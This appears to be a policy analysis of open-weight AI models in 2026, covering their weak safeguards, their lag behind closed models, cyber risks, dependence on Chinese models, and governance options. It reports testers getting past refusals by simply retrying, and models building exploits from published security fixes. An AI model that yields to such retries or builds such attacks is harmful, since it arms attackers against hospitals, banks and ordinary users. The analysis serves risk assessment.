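Tests of leading open-weight models have found weak safeguards. The non-profit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, tasks in offensive hacking and in biology with both harmful and legitimate uses. The model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past the refusals by trying again.

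Anthropic's researchers examined Z.ai's next model in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). They report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time but never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits from this comparison, but SaferAI and AISI found similar weaknesses in other models.

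The open-weight models in these tests were all Chinese, so the results don't show how much of the weakness comes from openness and how much from the developers' choices. Z.ai could have trained its models to refuse more requests. That would probably have reduced casual misuse, though a determined attacker could still have undone that training.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Estimates of the lag depend on what researchers measure. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first matched each open-weight model's score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot, was 93 days behind Claude Fable 5.1, the first such closed model to reach its score of 337. The lag had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it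 grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Epoch AI averaged the lag of open-weight models on its own capability index from January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum post covering 17 benchmarks, separates tests with public questions from tests with private ones. AISI and Barry estimated the lag for cybersecurity alone, Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Epoch AI published in October.

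| What the estimate covers | Lag | Source |
|---|---:|---|
| General capability, 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| General capability, average from January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Benchmarks with public questions | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Benchmarks with private questions | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Cybersecurity, July 2026 | 4–7 months | AISI |
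| Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months | Barry |

The longer lag on private questions suggests that public benchmarks overstate the capabilities of open-weight models, perhaps because the models' developers prepare more for public tests. The three-month estimate may therefore be too low for work that does not resemble a familiar benchmark.

Raschka's figure also leaves out models that developers have not released or, like Mythos 5, offer only to approved partners. So a European ministry that runs Kimi is probably more than three months behind an American agency with early access to Anthropic's newest model.

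The cyber lag has not changed in one clear direction. AISI's July estimate showed open-weight models catching up from the lag of six to ten months it had measured for most of 2025. That same month, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent in a joint British and American test of cyberattack ability, while leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did much better in different tests. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, found the two models about equal on three new simulated networks. Anthropic had launched Mythos 5 about five months before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights.

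### Relying on open-weight models

A model three months behind the frontier is good enough for most public services. A tax office that runs one on its own computers can keep using it through a dispute with Washington or Beijing. The newsletter Interconnects describes open-weight models as being in "perpetual catch-up", because closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, but the cost of a task falls sharply once an open-weight model can do it.

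The tax office still needs computers that can run the model before the dispute begins. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). At one byte each, they take up 3 terabytes, far more than the memory of a single AI chip. A region would probably run such a model on American processors, though the ones it already had would keep working under an export ban. Smaller models are easier to run. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year.

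When AI progress speeds up, a region that relies on open-weight models falls further behind in ability, even if those models stay the same number of months behind closed ones. AISI's estimate of how long AI's cyber capabilities take to double fell from eight months to 4.7. With a lag of six and a half months, the best closed model would be about 1.8 times as capable as the best open-weight one at the slower rate, and 2.6 times as capable at the faster rate.

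The more serious danger is that developers stop publishing new models. The House Homeland Security Committee says Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. New licences also require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. The committee attributes much of China's apparent progress to training on the outputs of American models, so Chinese developers might fall further behind if American companies prevented this. If publication ended, a region could keep the models it had, but a model that was three months behind the frontier would be fifteen months behind after a year.

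A region can reduce this risk by learning to improve the models it downloads. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro by further training K3, and another company could do the same with K3's published weights if it had enough computing power. This would cost far less than building a frontier developer.

But careless developers can use the same head start. Most Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights, and the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) describes a cycle in which wide use leads to improvements, which attract more users. The News, a Pakistani newspaper, reported the commission's view that this openness keeps China close to the frontier despite its limited computing power. More companies may then be close enough to the leaders to put pressure on the leaders' safety work.

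### Time for defenders

AISI describes the lag as preparation time, when people with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers have an equally capable model without safeguards. This was the purpose of Project Glasswing. Four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Z.ai released GLM-5.3. An American developer cited by the House committees said GLM-5.3 can build complete cyberattacks at a level comparable to Mythos Preview.

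Europe benefited less from those months than the United States did. ENISA already had a cyber model from OpenAI, but it got Mythos 5 only after GLM-5.3 was public. A four-month lag does little to help an agency if it spends most of that time negotiating access.

After a software flaw is found, the developer must still get a repair to users. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested GLM-5.3 on fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet delivered to users. The model worked backwards from the fixes to the flaws they repaired and built working attacks against six releases, at a cost of about $1,000 per release. Loading a web page was enough to let an attacker read files on the user's computer and steal passwords saved in the browser.

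Software makers can respond by shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it, whether or not their country has a frontier developer. But quick delivery won't help a hospital that takes weeks to install updates.

In late September and early October, attackers broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. Public reports cited by the House committees say the attackers used an open-source hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. The attacks show that the danger is real, but the attackers might have managed with a closed model.

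Defenders can use the same models, often cheaply. AISI paid an average of $12.50 a task for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro on tasks that both models solved every time. A Kenyan bank could use an open-weight model to check its software for flaws without waiting for Anthropic to approve the bank as a partner, but it would need staff who could fix the flaws the model found.

### Do widely used models spread norms?

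The House committees argue that a company adopting a model also takes on the influence of the model's developers, including their "priorities, assumptions, and choices". CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, similarly warns that wide use of Chinese models embeds Communist Party ideology and security weaknesses in foreign systems.

The committees' evidence includes documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). These models help Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimates that replacing one of them, which is part of a larger system, could take six months.

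*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) describes the committees' comparison of Chinese models with equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which American networks adopted quickly and later had to remove at great expense. The comparison works for the cost of switching but is weaker for spying, since the committees accept that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China. They also warn that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests miss, which is harder to dismiss because testers can only check situations they think of.

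None of this shows that Airbnb or DoorDash changed its approach to safety. The committees found that American companies chose Chinese models because they were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American ones. *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), published by the Chinese state outlet Global Times, quotes experts who called the inquiry politically driven and warned that it would raise American companies' costs.

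A developer that publishes a model's weights also has little control over how people use them. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or signed a commercial agreement with one. Anthropic could write limits on autonomous weapons into its contract with the Pentagon, but Alibaba has no contract with Airbnb. Alibaba could put safety conditions in a licence that law-abiding companies would probably respect, but the conditions wouldn't stop criminals.

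A developer's default settings may influence the products built on its model, because busy companies often keep defaults they have no reason to change. If a model rarely refuses dangerous requests, products built on it will probably rarely refuse them either, unless someone adds a filter. A European developer could spread better practice by publishing a good model with a working filter and the tests used to check it. Small companies might adopt all three, even though anyone could remove the filter.

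Published models can also affect how well other developers' precautions work. When Z.ai published GLM-5.3, it largely determined how long Anthropic's restriction on Mythos Preview could protect people who had never used either company's models. This is the clearest example of a published model affecting safety, and it made people less safe. A European developer could not have the opposite effect by withholding its own weights while others published theirs.

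In response to the Chinese releases, the chairmen of the two House committees now want a national effort to build American models that companies can download and adapt. If this succeeds, American companies may release open models with safeguards no better than those on the Chinese ones.

### One project shared by several states

*Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* argues that most countries face a "dependency dilemma", in which relying on foreign AI exposes them to exploitation but using less AI weakens them. A shared project, although expensive, could free them from this choice. It could also let several governments oversee one model, so that no company or state could release it alone.

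Members would not necessarily have to pool their data. The article describes work by GENCI, France's agency for high-performance computing, and the University of Bristol on federated learning, in which each centre trains on its own data and shares the resulting changes to the model rather than the data. This protects privacy, but members would need a way to check one another's contributions, because a faulty or malicious one could damage the shared model.

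Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a joint project that would concentrate development. The United States and its allies would train frontier models together in highly secure facilities, and the project would eventually absorb the remaining ones. Belfield thinks this could be safer, more legitimate and less open to misuse than projects run by large technology companies or single states.

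In the race models, a separate project for mid-sized economies would add a competitor, while Belfield's proposal would remove several. But allies would have to trust a project led by the United States, which in September 2026 put its own safety tests ahead of Britain's. They would need formal rights that a change of policy in Washington could not take away, such as a vote on each release.

### Concentration or resilience

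Belfield argues for concentration more broadly because a few developers are easier to oversee than many. Training a frontier model takes enormous data centres that are hard to hide, so regulators could focus on five to ten of the world's largest companies. Production of the chips is also concentrated, with only one to three companies involved in many of the steps. By comparison, each of the internationally controlled goods with both civilian and nuclear weapons uses has six to 59 manufacturers.

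Governments could use this to require risk assessments before training, inspect data centres and eventually decide which models a company may release. A developer that refused could not buy enough chips. Belfield would extend the system through an international agency and an agreement not to export advanced chips to countries without approved rules.

The plan assumes that computing power will continue to drive progress. Belfield acknowledges that much better algorithms, or ways to spread training across many sites, would weaken the case for the plan. The federated methods that appeal to mid-sized economies could therefore make oversight harder if they became good enough for frontier training. Published weights are a more immediate problem, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it.

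Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They favour many kinds of defence and consider the most neglected to be resilience, which is society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. In cybersecurity, resilience could mean installing updates faster and keeping backups that let a hospital reopen the day after an attack. Two of them had earlier compared AI with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They believe people and organisations will adapt more slowly than AI improves, which will slow AI's effects on society.

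Slow adaptation is a problem for this position too. A criminal group can start using a new model the day it appears, while a hospital may need a year to replace its old software. Supporters of concentration can also point to harms for which no adequate defence exists yet, such as an engineered pandemic.

Concentrating development in a few companies also has risks. A single theft of a model's weights could undo years of control, and Belfield reported in 2024 that no company met even the third of RAND's five security levels. A small group of approved developers could also use the rules to keep out competitors. Ben Brooks of the German start-up Black Forest Labs warned that arbitrary thresholds would "chill open innovation" (Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen, 2026, *Europe’s AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown*).

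Evidence from 2026 favours resilience as the response to cyberattacks, because restricting Mythos delayed public access to a comparable model by only about four months. The delay still helped organisations that could repair their software in time, so delay and better defences work well together. The case for keeping a capable model's weights private is much stronger for biological weapons, because one successful attack could kill many people and a defence could take years to build.

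A middle power can improve its resilience on its own, but it can't restrict access to models while Chinese companies publish theirs. Its best chance to influence an open-weight model comes before the weights are public. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November. Testers with access to the model during those twelve days could have asked Moonshot to strengthen its safeguards or withhold the weights.
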